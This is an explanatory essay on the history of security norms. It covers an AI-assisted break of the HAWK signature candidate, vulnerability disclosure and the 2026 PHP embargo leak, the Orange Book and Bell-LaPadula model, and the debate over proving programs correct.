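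Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on July 28 that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found the symmetry. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, directed by a researcher who wasn't an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and another made it work.

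Anthropic reported that the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, on the smallest version of HAWK, which the designers had offered as a challenge. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) objects that this pair of numbers isn't in the technical paper, which gives 2⁶² and 2³⁸ on one way of counting and 2⁷⁴ and 2⁵² on another. The work falls by a factor of at least four million on any of these counts, and the attack recovers a key of this size in a few hours on a single server.

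The attack still could not break the versions meant for real use in practice. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that it reduced the work of recovering a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for one version and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the other. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was that it was small and fast. Anthropic sent HAWK's designers the attack in June, and they withdrew the scheme on July 29, a day after the attack was published.

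The process worked much better for HAWK than for Dual EC. No product depended on HAWK, the people who found the flaw warned the designers privately, and the designers accepted the result.

### How much is a survived review worth?

Cryptographers usually trust a design more the longer it has survived. The cases of HAWK and SIKE suggest that the number of years is a poor measure of how hard anyone has looked for attacks. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, that the attack on HAWK applied well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Green thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

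HAWK's designers considered the failure of human review less serious. One of them, Léo Ducas, told Leiden University in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Van Gent believed in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. NIST had also asked for more work on this part of the design. On this account, people would probably have found the flaw before HAWK became a standard.

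That may be true, but it is less comforting than it sounds. If a design can be one modest step from failure while experts are publishing papers about it, then the lack of a known break is weak evidence that less-studied designs are secure. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* expresses most concern about the private and specialized ciphers in industrial equipment and small devices, which may be unbroken only because nobody has examined them. Companies can no longer assume that a good attack would cost too much to attempt.

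Heavy review does seem to buy something. Anthropic pointed the same model at AES, which cryptographers have studied since the 1990s. The model improved the best attack on a weakened version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, making it 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing, which is hopeless in practice, and the full cipher stood. Twenty-five years of attacks on AES are much better evidence than two years on HAWK. (AES also has a messier structure, which gives an attacker less to work with, so the comparison isn't purely about review.)

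Researchers now also have to check a growing number of claimed attacks, some of which are wrong. The norm works best when these get the same hostile scrutiny as designs, as one attack on HAWK did. In June 2026 Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described an attack that would be much more devastating than Anthropic's if four plausible assumptions held. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, recounts spending two days building the attack with the help of AI models. One step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK, and in none of 51 trials at twice that size. Within five days of posting the paper, Nelson and colleagues publicly acknowledged that one assumption didn't support their conclusion.

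Anthropic's model took a week to discover the attack on weakened AES, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run it and see whether it produced a key. On NIST's public forum, Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a proof that a computer can check or a demonstration on a scaled-down target. If other cryptographers adopt this, it would add a rule to the norm of attacking one another's work in public.

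### Publishing flaws in software people already use

Anyone could attack HAWK publicly without harming anybody, because nobody used it. But publishing a flaw in a web browser warns users and helps attackers at the same time, so computer security researchers had to work out a separate norm about when to publish.

Software companies at first preferred that nobody publish security flaws. Researchers complained that companies then ignored their reports for months, and in the 1990s many researchers turned to full disclosure, posting everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called this "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping people write that year's internet worms. Companies also objected that a good patch needs testing on many versions of a product, and that customers need time to install it.

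Most of the field settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes after a delay. If the delay has no limit, this amounts to secrecy, so it matters whether the threat of publication makes companies act.

The best-known evidence is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues. It tracked software flaws recorded by CERT, a US center that coordinates security reports, and by the security company SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. The study was observational, and the flaws that became public may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't capture, but the effect is large and in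 the direction advocates of disclosure had predicted.

Arora had also found evidence for the companies' side. He, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang counted attacks on decoy computers for *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006). Attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw, and many users are slow to install the patch.

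Google's Project Zero, a team that has hunted for flaws in other companies' products since 2014, made the deadline strict. It gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, whether or not a patch exists. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that this felt less like a principle than a "gotcha". Google soon allowed an extra 14 days for a vendor whose patch was nearly ready.

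Project Zero has kept adjusting the rule since then. According to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, the team ran a trial in which it withheld details for the full 90 days even when the patch came early, partly to encourage more thorough patches. Anderson reports in *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that vendors still complained of too little time, and the team began to wait 30 days after a patch before giving technical details. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets a 7-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

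Google told SecurityWeek that the benefits of a consistent policy "outweigh the risk of inconvenience to a small number of vendors." In 2020 it reported that vendors fixed 97.7% of Project Zero's findings in time, a strikingly high rate given that no law required them to. But Google is unusually powerful, and a lone researcher who set the same deadline might be threatened with legal action.

### The PHP leak of 2026

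Coordinated disclosure depends on everyone who knows about a flaw keeping it secret until the agreed day. In October 2026 that secrecy broke down over PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites.

PHP's maintainers had known about an underlying fault since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit it or a good way to fix it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security company Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, using an OpenAI model. By August 11, a Calif researcher had found that attackers could exploit the fault, and OpenAI's researchers found the same thing that day. Another company, Wiz, discovered the problem independently. Under some conditions, an outsider could take over a web server without a password.

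The repair took two months. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, planned to release it on October 22, and distributors of the software received it early so that everyone could update at once. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* sets out how the plan unraveled:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalog numbers circulate online, with an exaggerated severity score but no technical details |
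| October 20, 19:30 | The foundation moves the release forward by a day |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its own demonstration |
| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a security company with early access, releases software containing the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | Scheduled time of the official release |

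Some of this was confusion rather than bad faith. A consultant who had posted the catalog numbers apologized. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the consultant had heard there was no embargo from a contact, who had heard it from someone else. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the company's early release as a decision he made after talking to other researchers. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the foundation thought the release disregarded weeks of coordination, because attackers could study the fix before most users could install it.

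The foundation could do little except complain. In *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, the security company Akamai scolded those who had broken the embargo and wrote that the system is not legally binding and works because participants want it to. A maintainer can leave an offender off the next list of early recipients, but that would also delay protection for the offender's customers. Medical editors don't face this problem when they reject an unregistered trial.

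The leak probably did less damage than people feared. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* counted millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes the first confirmed campaign. It began on October 23, a day after the originally planned release date, and targeted firewalls running outdated software, so they might well have been breached even without the leak. A month after the release, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched.

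AI strains the norm in a different way. A long embargo makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and several teams found this one within weeks. The foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, had said there were no reports of exploitation before the fix, but Amazon said it had seen attacks four days before the patch, which would be before the leak. If Amazon is right, attackers were already exploiting the flaw while defenders were still keeping it secret.

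The PHP maintainers needed 71 days from Calif's discovery of the flaw to release a fix, so a deadline shorter than that would have made the flaw public before users had a fix. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that AI has made the usual 90-day window pointless. But attackers can also use the time that defenders need, and no single number of days solves both problems.

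OpenAI has proposed a procedure for such cases, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). It has asked for help deciding how long the window should be and how to weigh early warning for many organizations against the greater risk of a leak. Under the proposal, the software's maintainers make the final decision about who is told early. For PHP, the maintainer is a foundation with one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026).

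## Why did the first agreed definition of computer security lose its hold?

When computers ran one program at a time in a locked room, a guard and background checks on the staff seemed enough to protect them. Time-sharing systems, which spread during the 1960s, let several people use one machine at once from terminals in other rooms or buildings. The users' programs and data now shared the machine's memory.

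Early computer systems did little to isolate users from one another. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Marvin Schaefer recalls joining a research company in Santa Monica in 1965, where he and some colleagues wrote a small program called CANCER. It took over the operating system and moved other people's programs to make room for their own. Sometimes it crashed the machine, but the staff attributed this to college kids having fun.

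The armed forces couldn't be so relaxed. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, did mostly unclassified work but occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted people without security clearance to keep using computers that also held the plans for those missions.

Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation and Bernard Peters of the NSA described the security problem of shared computers at a conference in 1967. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) treats this session as the moment when the problem became clear. Ware warned that a shared machine might pass one user's information to another. Peters said that designers had to treat every program as hostile. Some commercial systems already stopped one program from overwriting another's memory, which guards against accidents but not against a spy, who only needs to read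 that memory. Peters wanted the operating system to block both reading and overwriting, and wanted its critical parts to be small enough to test thoroughly. He guessed that this would add about 10% to the cost, which now looks very optimistic.

### Two reports and the penetration teams

The Department of Defense soon discovered it had no policy on any of this, when a contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a computer it used for a classified aircraft project. In 1970, a task force chaired by Ware reported that existing technology could not protect classified information on a machine open to uncleared users. It also proposed that computers label users, terminals and files with the military's levels for paper documents: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Officials classified the report, so few people outside defense read it.

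Major Roger Schell of the Air Force thought that Ware's group had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second study from a panel of experts. Their report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, by the consultant James P. Anderson (1972), estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the Air Force alone $100 million a year.

The panel drew on the work of penetration teams, or "tiger teams", which tried to break into systems with the owner's permission. Every known team had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt wouldn't have shown that a system was secure, because the result depended on the team's skill.

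According to Schaefer, repairing the flaws that a team found often made a system easier to break into the next time, because the patches introduced new flaws. Some owners refused to believe the results until they watched a remote user take over their machine.

Schell and a young lieutenant, Paul Karger, gave a striking demonstration on Multics, an operating system designed from the start to be secure. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes how they planted a harmless trap door in the Multics development system at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, then unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. They hinted at the trap door in their published report, but nobody found it for about another year.

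The penetration teams had a strong security mindset, but they couldn't use it to determine when a system was finished. Anderson's panel therefore wanted to define security first and then design a system to meet the definition, as cryptographers did a decade later.

The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and everything they might want to use. It had three requirements:

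- It must check every access.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell operating system called GCOS III to show how a system could fail all three. The hardware confined each program to its own part of memory but suspended this check for most of the time the operating system was working on the program's behalf. Penetration teams had repeatedly got past the system's defenses. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyze completely.

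Schell called the software part of a reference monitor a security kernel. The first demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

### No reading up, no writing down

A kernel also needs rules to enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the most influential set between 1972 and 1976 at Mitre, a research organization that worked for the Air Force.

Number the four levels from 0 for unclassified to 3 for top secret. The first rule, no reading up, lets a user read a file only if

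level(user) ≥ level(file)

Suppose Alice has a secret clearance and tries to open a top-secret file of missile ranges. Her level is 2 and the file's is 3, so the kernel blocks her. She can still read secret, confidential and unclassified files.

For paper documents this is nearly enough, because the military trusts people with a clearance not to copy secrets into unclassified folders, but it can't extend that trust to every program they run. Suppose Alice is a spy. She writes a calculator and gives it to Bob, who has a top-secret clearance. When Bob runs it, the calculator has his access, so it can read the missile file without breaking the first rule. Then, without Bob's knowledge, it copies the ranges into a secret file that Alice can read. A program like this is called a Trojan horse, a term that an NSA member of Anderson's panel introduced.

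The second rule, no writing down, stops the calculator. A program that is reading file A may write to file B only if

level(B) ≥ level(A)

The missile file is at level 3 and Alice's file is at level 2, so the kernel blocks the copy. Nobody has to inspect the calculator, because the rule holds whatever the program does.

Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts in a secure state and obeys the rules at every change will stay secure. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel that followed such a model was "penetration-proof". By then, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, specialists broadly agreed on the main problem, the kernel as its solution, and Bell and LaPadula's definition of security.

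### Where the rules broke down

The second rule was too strict for ordinary work. On a shared computer, for example, one program sends everyone's documents to the printers. It must be able to read top-secret documents, so the rule forbids it to send anything to a printer for unclassified work. Designers had to exempt such programs, which they called trusted subjects, and then show separately that each one could be trusted. Backup programs and network connections needed exemptions too.

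The rules were also too loose, because they didn't cover every route by which information could travel. Most computers stop anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. Bob's calculator can exploit this by opening one of Alice's secret files to signal a 1 and leaving it closed to signal a 0. Alice's program repeatedly tries to write to the file and records which attempts fail. This leaks the missile ranges one bit at a time, although the calculator has only read a file it was allowed to read.

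Routes like this are called covert channels. Designers could slow them down, but removing them all would have made the machine very slow. One project settled for reducing them to "acceptable bandwidths." A 1976 analysis had shown that no general method could decide whether an arbitrary system was safe. Schaefer recalls that, partly for these reasons, specialists began calling their systems "trusted" instead of "secure."

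Goldwasser and Micali's definition of a secure cipher avoided this difficulty because it covered anything the attacker could learn. Bell and LaPadula instead listed operations that a system must refuse, so an attacker could learn a secret without breaking a rule. In the 1980s Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference, a definition closer to the cryptographers'. It requires that nothing one group of users does can affect what another group sees. This requirement applies to covert channels too, but critics complained that it constrained designers even more.

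John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory also attacked the proof. His *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the theorem also holds for models that are obviously not secure. His best-known example, System Z, responds to any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest level. Everyone can then read everything without breaking a rule, because nothing is secret any more. Bell, the model's co-author, replied in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988) that McLean had confused a scientist's model, a simplified picture for studying a problem, with a logician's. That may be a fair defense of the model, but it doesn't make the theorem good evidence that a system is safe.

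Users had the more practical complaint that systems built on the model were hard to use. Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which an email system built on the model was almost unusable. Under the second rule, someone with a top-secret message open can't send an unclassified reply.

### The Orange Book

By the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, had decided that the government should stop paying for special secure systems. Instead, it should publish criteria, evaluate commercial products against them for free, and let purchasing officers choose from a list of the products that passed. An evaluation center opened at the NSA in 1981, and in August 1983 the center published the criteria in an orange cover.

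Some advisers had wanted each vendor to choose requirements to suit its product. Schell argued for a single ranking because purchasing officers did not know how to compare security designs, and the drafters agreed with him. The counts below come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main addition at this class | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (the product failed to reach a higher class) | – |
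| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry classification labels, which the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | The design follows a formal security model and deals with covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | The design meets the reference monitor's requirements | 5 |
| A1 | A mathematical proof links the design to the model | 4 |

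Even class A1 asked for a proof of the design only, because proving all the code of a kernel was still impractical.

The drafters expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up. They called B1 "training wheels" and thought the interesting work would begin at B2. But vendors had trouble even at the bottom of the scale. The first public draft named IBM's RACF as a likely C2 product, but RACF got only a C1, apparently because it didn't guarantee that a new file would contain no data left over from a deleted one.

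That requirement was at least in the text. Others were much less clear, and the drafters had removed their examples of real systems before publication. Most of the evaluators hadn't written the criteria and had to work out what the requirements meant. Vendors and evaluators argued over the meaning in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries.

Evaluation was also slow. By 1990 the center was completing about five evaluations a year, often with staff who had little experience with complex systems. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* reports that many ratings arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

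The first A1 system, Honeywell's SCOMP, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. The company aimed for B3 and did no more formal proof.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) got further. It had a prototype kernel for its VAX computers running in 1984, but customers didn't begin full trials until late 1989. By then the hardware was old, many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations, and the kernel still couldn't connect to Ethernet, the standard office network. Export controls would have blocked many foreign sales. DEC canceled the product in 1990, although the trials had gone well and the developers thought it could earn an A1 rating. The manager responsible was Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel.

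### Why didn't anyone buy it?

One explanation is that the definition suited armies and hardly anyone else. Banks care about secrecy, but they worry more about someone altering an account. Bell and LaPadula's rules don't address this, and would even let Alice write to a top-secret file that she isn't allowed to read. Companies also had no system of clearances for the labels to match. (Machine-learning researchers later settled on a similarly narrow definition when they measured robustness by small changes to images.)

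The Orange Book did meet some commercial needs. The National Academies describe a customer who told a sales representative that he had no use for its features, then named several of them in his own words when he listed what he needed. Still, by 1990 it was clear that most commercial customers wouldn't use the mandatory labels.

This can't explain why the armed forces, whose own rules the definition copied, bought so few highly rated machines. Slow evaluation is part of the reason, because a purchasing officer who insisted on a high rating got an expensive and outdated machine. Most officers chose newer, less secure machines instead. Low sales kept prices high and gave vendors less reason to try again.

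But vendors accepted evaluation when they expected it to be profitable. In 1987 a government committee told agencies to use C2 systems by 1992. The number of C2 evaluations then grew markedly, though the evaluation center and criteria stayed the same. But C2 was much easier to reach than A1, since most companies could add the required features to products they already sold.

The government never pressed as hard for the higher classes. The National Academies committee examined 30 government requests for bids from 1989. Five contained no security requirements. Thirteen cited the official standards, but three of the five military requests among them didn't specify an Orange Book class. In another case the Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product met it. The sample is small, but it supports the vendors' complaint that agencies asked for security and then waived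 it.

I would be a mistake to blame the buyers alone, however.

Lipner argues that government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. The definition also described a single shared machine, and by 1990 the pressing problems were in networks, where it was often unclear what counted as a user or a file.

### Sound engineering or a cautionary tale?

The people who had built the early systems thought the field had abandoned something that worked. Karger and Schell, whose paper includes the heading "Security has gotten worse, not better", point to DEC's kernel and to GEMSOS, an A1 kernel for ordinary processors, as proof that the engineering was practical. They blame the Air Force for ending its research in 1976, when the work was going well and cost little by military standards, and vendors for ignoring the results.

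They also think vendors sold security the wrong way. Honeywell put its new controls into every copy of Multics, so application developers had to make their software work with them. Other companies offered a secure version as an extra, and many developers didn't know it existed. Vendors said customers wouldn't pay for strong security, while customers said nobody had offered them a mainstream product that had it. Multics fits this argument poorly, because it did offer customers that choice, at class B2, and its vendor was still preparing to discontinue it by 1990.

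Bell took a similar view to Karger and Schell. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005), he maintained that the principles behind the model still held. *CERIAS Seminar Presentation* (Winkworth, 2010) summarizes a lecture in which Bell presented systems that had never had a documented breach or needed a security patch. That record is impressive, but attackers have less reason to study a system that few people use.

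Lipner calls the history a cautionary tale for anyone who wants to mandate better security. He accepts that the Orange Book made vendors take notice and may have spread basic features such as access controls. But he thinks it led researchers into unproductive work, including formal models of rules that customers didn't want, and that the harm outweighed the good. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book around 1999. In 2014 the American branch of that scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

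Lipner's strongest evidence is that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. This counts heavily against the evaluations that most vendors went through, but much less against kernels, since only 15 of the 76 Orange Book evaluations were at B2 or above. Neither side is neutral, since Lipner canceled DEC's kernel, Karger had worked on it, and Schell helped design GEMSOS. Only years of attacks on a widely used A1 system could have settled the question, and no vendor sold enough copies for that.

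## Why did programmers not agree to specify and prove their programs?

When the Orange Book required mathematical proof for its highest class in 1983, programmers had already been arguing for more than a decade about whether ordinary software needed proofs. Much of the argument goes back to two conferences that NATO's Science Committee sponsored in 1968 and 1969.

### Garmisch and Rome

More than fifty people met at Garmisch in Bavaria in October 1968 to discuss what the organizers called "software engineering". The organizers chose the name to be provocative, because programming had none of the theory or discipline of established engineering. The participants' favorite example was IBM's operating system OS/360, which had reportedly taken at least 5,000 person-years. One participant compared the way people built software to the Wright brothers building a whole airplane, pushing it off a cliff,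 letting it crash and starting again.

*Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the conference report, shows that participants agreed less than the meeting's reputation suggests. Some spoke of a "software crisis", while others disliked the word "crisis" because payroll and sorting programs worked well enough and only large systems were in serious trouble. An IBM employee said that OS/360 users seemed reasonably satisfied. Brian Randell, an editor of the report, asked whether any existing system was good enough for lives to depend on it from one second to the next. But nearly everyone accepted that large systems were unreliable and that programmers lacked the methods to build them well.

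They were also a narrower group than many later accounts imply. *Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) found that 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to the programming language Algol or languages based on it. None managed business programming for an ordinary company, and apparently none had worked on the core of OS/360. In Haigh's view, talk of a software crisis became common mainly after a 1972 lecture by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

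The follow-up meeting near Rome in October 1969 was supposed to settle on techniques. Buxton and Randell (1970), who edited its report, *Software Engineering Techniques*, thought the meeting's main result was the discovery of a "communication gap". Christopher Strachey, a theorist, had heard that managers of large projects felt like monkeys on show to the theoreticians, while the theoreticians felt that nobody let them speak. He proposed testing the new methods on a pilot project large enough to have real management problems. Nobody could say how large that was, and the field had, in Kuhn's terms, no solved example to copy.

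The organizers had also hoped to win support for an international software institute. Randell (2018) recalls in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that the discussions were ill-tempered and that the skeptics defeated the idea. One of them, Tom Simpson of IBM, wrote a satire about an institute for producing masterpieces. The institute promotes a bright student named L. da Vinci to manager and puts him in charge of buying paint.

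Participants also disagreed about how to establish that a program was correct. Dijkstra said that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Alan Perlis, an American pioneer of programming languages, thought a few well-chosen tests would be enough. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare said that proof was laborious and expensive, but perhaps not a luxury for crucial parts of a program. Peter Lucas of IBM described a proof that had exposed a compiler error missed by IBM's product tests. He was convinced that the proof had cost less than the meetings about whether the compiler was correct.

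Dijkstra later worked on proving programs correct. Randell, who considered himself a less skilled programmer, worked on keeping systems dependable despite remaining bugs.

### What a program proof proves

The same month as the Rome meeting, Hoare published *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which gave programmers a way to write down exactly what they were proving. A claim about a program has three parts, now called a Hoare triple:

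{precondition} program {postcondition}

It means that if the precondition is true when the program starts, and the program finishes, then the postcondition will be true at the end. Here is a triple for a cash machine, where ":=" means "becomes":

{balance ≥ amount} balance := balance − amount {balance ≥ 0}

The proof replaces "balance" in the postcondition with the value that the program gives it. The result, balance − amount ≥ 0, is another way of writing the precondition, so the triple is true. A test might show that withdrawing 30 from an account of 100 leaves 70, but the proof covers every possible balance and amount.

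A different program, "balance := 0", satisfies the same specification, since zero is not less than zero, but it takes all the customer's money. The specification doesn't define how much should be left. A stricter postcondition, that the new balance must equal the old balance minus the amount, rules this program out. But it still lets a customer withdraw −50 and gain 50, because it doesn't require the amount to be positive.

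Longer programs need many such steps, and each step's postcondition is the next step's precondition. Loops are harder because someone has to find a statement that stays true however many times the loop runs.

### The dispute of 1979

Ten years later, Perlis, Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton, who had spotted the flaw in the poker scheme, attacked the whole effort to prove programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). The paper starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. After a proof is published, colleagues read it, restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work, and this is how they find mistakes. One published proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found its fatal flaw.

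"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that program proofs are long and dull, so they would never get the scrutiny that mathematicians give each other's proofs. Nobody is eager to show a colleague twenty thousand lines of routine deductions.

They also doubted that real software had specifications worth proving programs against. The French national railroad's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates. Requirements changed daily, and a one-line change to a program might invalidate its proof. Someone had to turn what users wanted into a formal specification, a step that no proof could check. Finally, they feared overconfidence in proved programs. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for such programs, had made no special provision for errors while a program was running, on the grounds that proved programs shouldn't have any.

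Many readers were delighted with the article. Eleven people wrote to the journal about it, including Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Allan Pomerantz, a business manager, said the article was the first he had enjoyed in the journal since 1973, and that it explained why he needn't bother with proofs.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that an unproved program was a conjecture, like an unproved theorem. The journal's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, had rules about indentation and comments in the programs it printed, but didn't require authors to show that the programs were correct. Lamport wanted it to require a convincing argument for correctness, as mathematical journals do for theorems. This would have made the association a gatekeeper, as medical editors later became for trial registration, but it didn't take up the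 idea.

Another letter, from W. D. Maurer, answered the objections one by one. He argued that people trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine code they produce, so a computer could likewise check long proofs. Maurer conceded that no proof could show what users want. A proved program might still mail out a check for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. He offered to prove a two-page check-writing program for about $10,000, but admitted that this wasn't worth the money.

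Maurer also described driving away from a colleague's office, suddenly seeing why an eleven-line sorting program must always finish, and rushing back to explain. He had realized that twice the number of out-of-order pairs, minus the current position, plus 99, falls at every step and can't go below zero. De Millo and his coauthors replied that this proved their point, because the program was short and interesting, and nobody would turn the car around for an accounting package. They added that there was no objective evidence that proofs found errors better than ordinary testing did.

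In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport granted that the article made excellent observations, but complained that it offered a choice between ignoring proof altogether and accepting a naive version of it. He admitted that proof had plenty of naive proponents.

The argument about scrutiny has weakened the most, because modern proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean check every step with a small core of code. Experts can examine that core once and then rely on it for thousands of proofs that nobody reads. The objection about specifications remains much stronger, and Maurer had already accepted most of it.

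### Reliable without proof

By the 1990s most programmers had never proved a program correct, yet software worked better than pessimists had expected. Hoare (1996) tried to explain why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, professionally written code had between 1 and 10 errors per thousand lines, but software errors could explain only about ten of the several thousand deaths blamed on dependence on computers.

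Hoare credited the methods of other branches of engineering: careful review of designs, tests aimed at likely faults, and years of removing errors from products already in use. He thought proof had played a small direct role, though the ideas behind it had helped people understand what good practice was.

This admission by the method's own inventor largely explains why programmers never converged on proof. They had a cheaper alternative that usually worked. How well it works depends on the kind of software. Randell points out that products with millions of users improve because the users find the bugs, whereas a large system built for one customer doesn't have enough users for this. His example is a patient-records project for England's National Health Service, which the government effectively abandoned in 2011.

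Ordinary use also does not protect against attackers, who look for the bugs that customers almost never encounter. Randell notes that nobody at the NATO conferences foresaw malicious use.

### Where regulators required specifications

Programmers did adopt careful specification in aviation, where they had little choice. In 1982 RTCA, an American body in which industry and government write aviation standards together, published DO-178, a guide to developing aircraft software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to show that software is safe, and a manufacturer can't sell an airliner without FAA certification.

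Under the current version, DO-178C, developers first work out what would happen if a piece of software failed, and this determines its level. The strictest level, A, is for software whose failure could cause a crash. Developers must write the requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test the code against it. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a warning that sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, one test makes both conditions true, and two more make each of them false in turn.

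None of this requires proof, although a 2011 supplement lets developers use proofs in place of some tests. Fatal airliner crashes caused by code that departed from its requirements are extremely rare, if there have been any. But the process does much less to prevent bad requirements. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. The software did what Boeing had specified. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

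In medicine, the equivalent pressure came after patients had died. The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiation therapy machine that could deliver either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of the patients died.

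In two of the accidents, both in Tyler, Texas, an operator had typed "x" for X-rays and then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time part of the software didn't register the change. The screen showed the right treatment, but the patient got the strong beam without the target. An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar bug, but it had hurt nobody because independent hardware locks stopped the beam. The manufacturer had left those locks out of the Therac-25, and its safety analysis excluded programming errors.

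When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated, its staff noted that there appeared to be no software specifications or test plan. In 1990, Congress gave the agency power over how companies design devices, and rules that took effect in 1997 required manufacturers to document what a device must do and check the design against it. The agency can keep a product off the market or demand changes after a recall.

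The FDA's own figures support De Millo and his coauthors' point that programs in use keep changing. Of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 to software, and 192 of those to errors that companies introduced when they changed the software after release.

### Do proved programs have fewer bugs?

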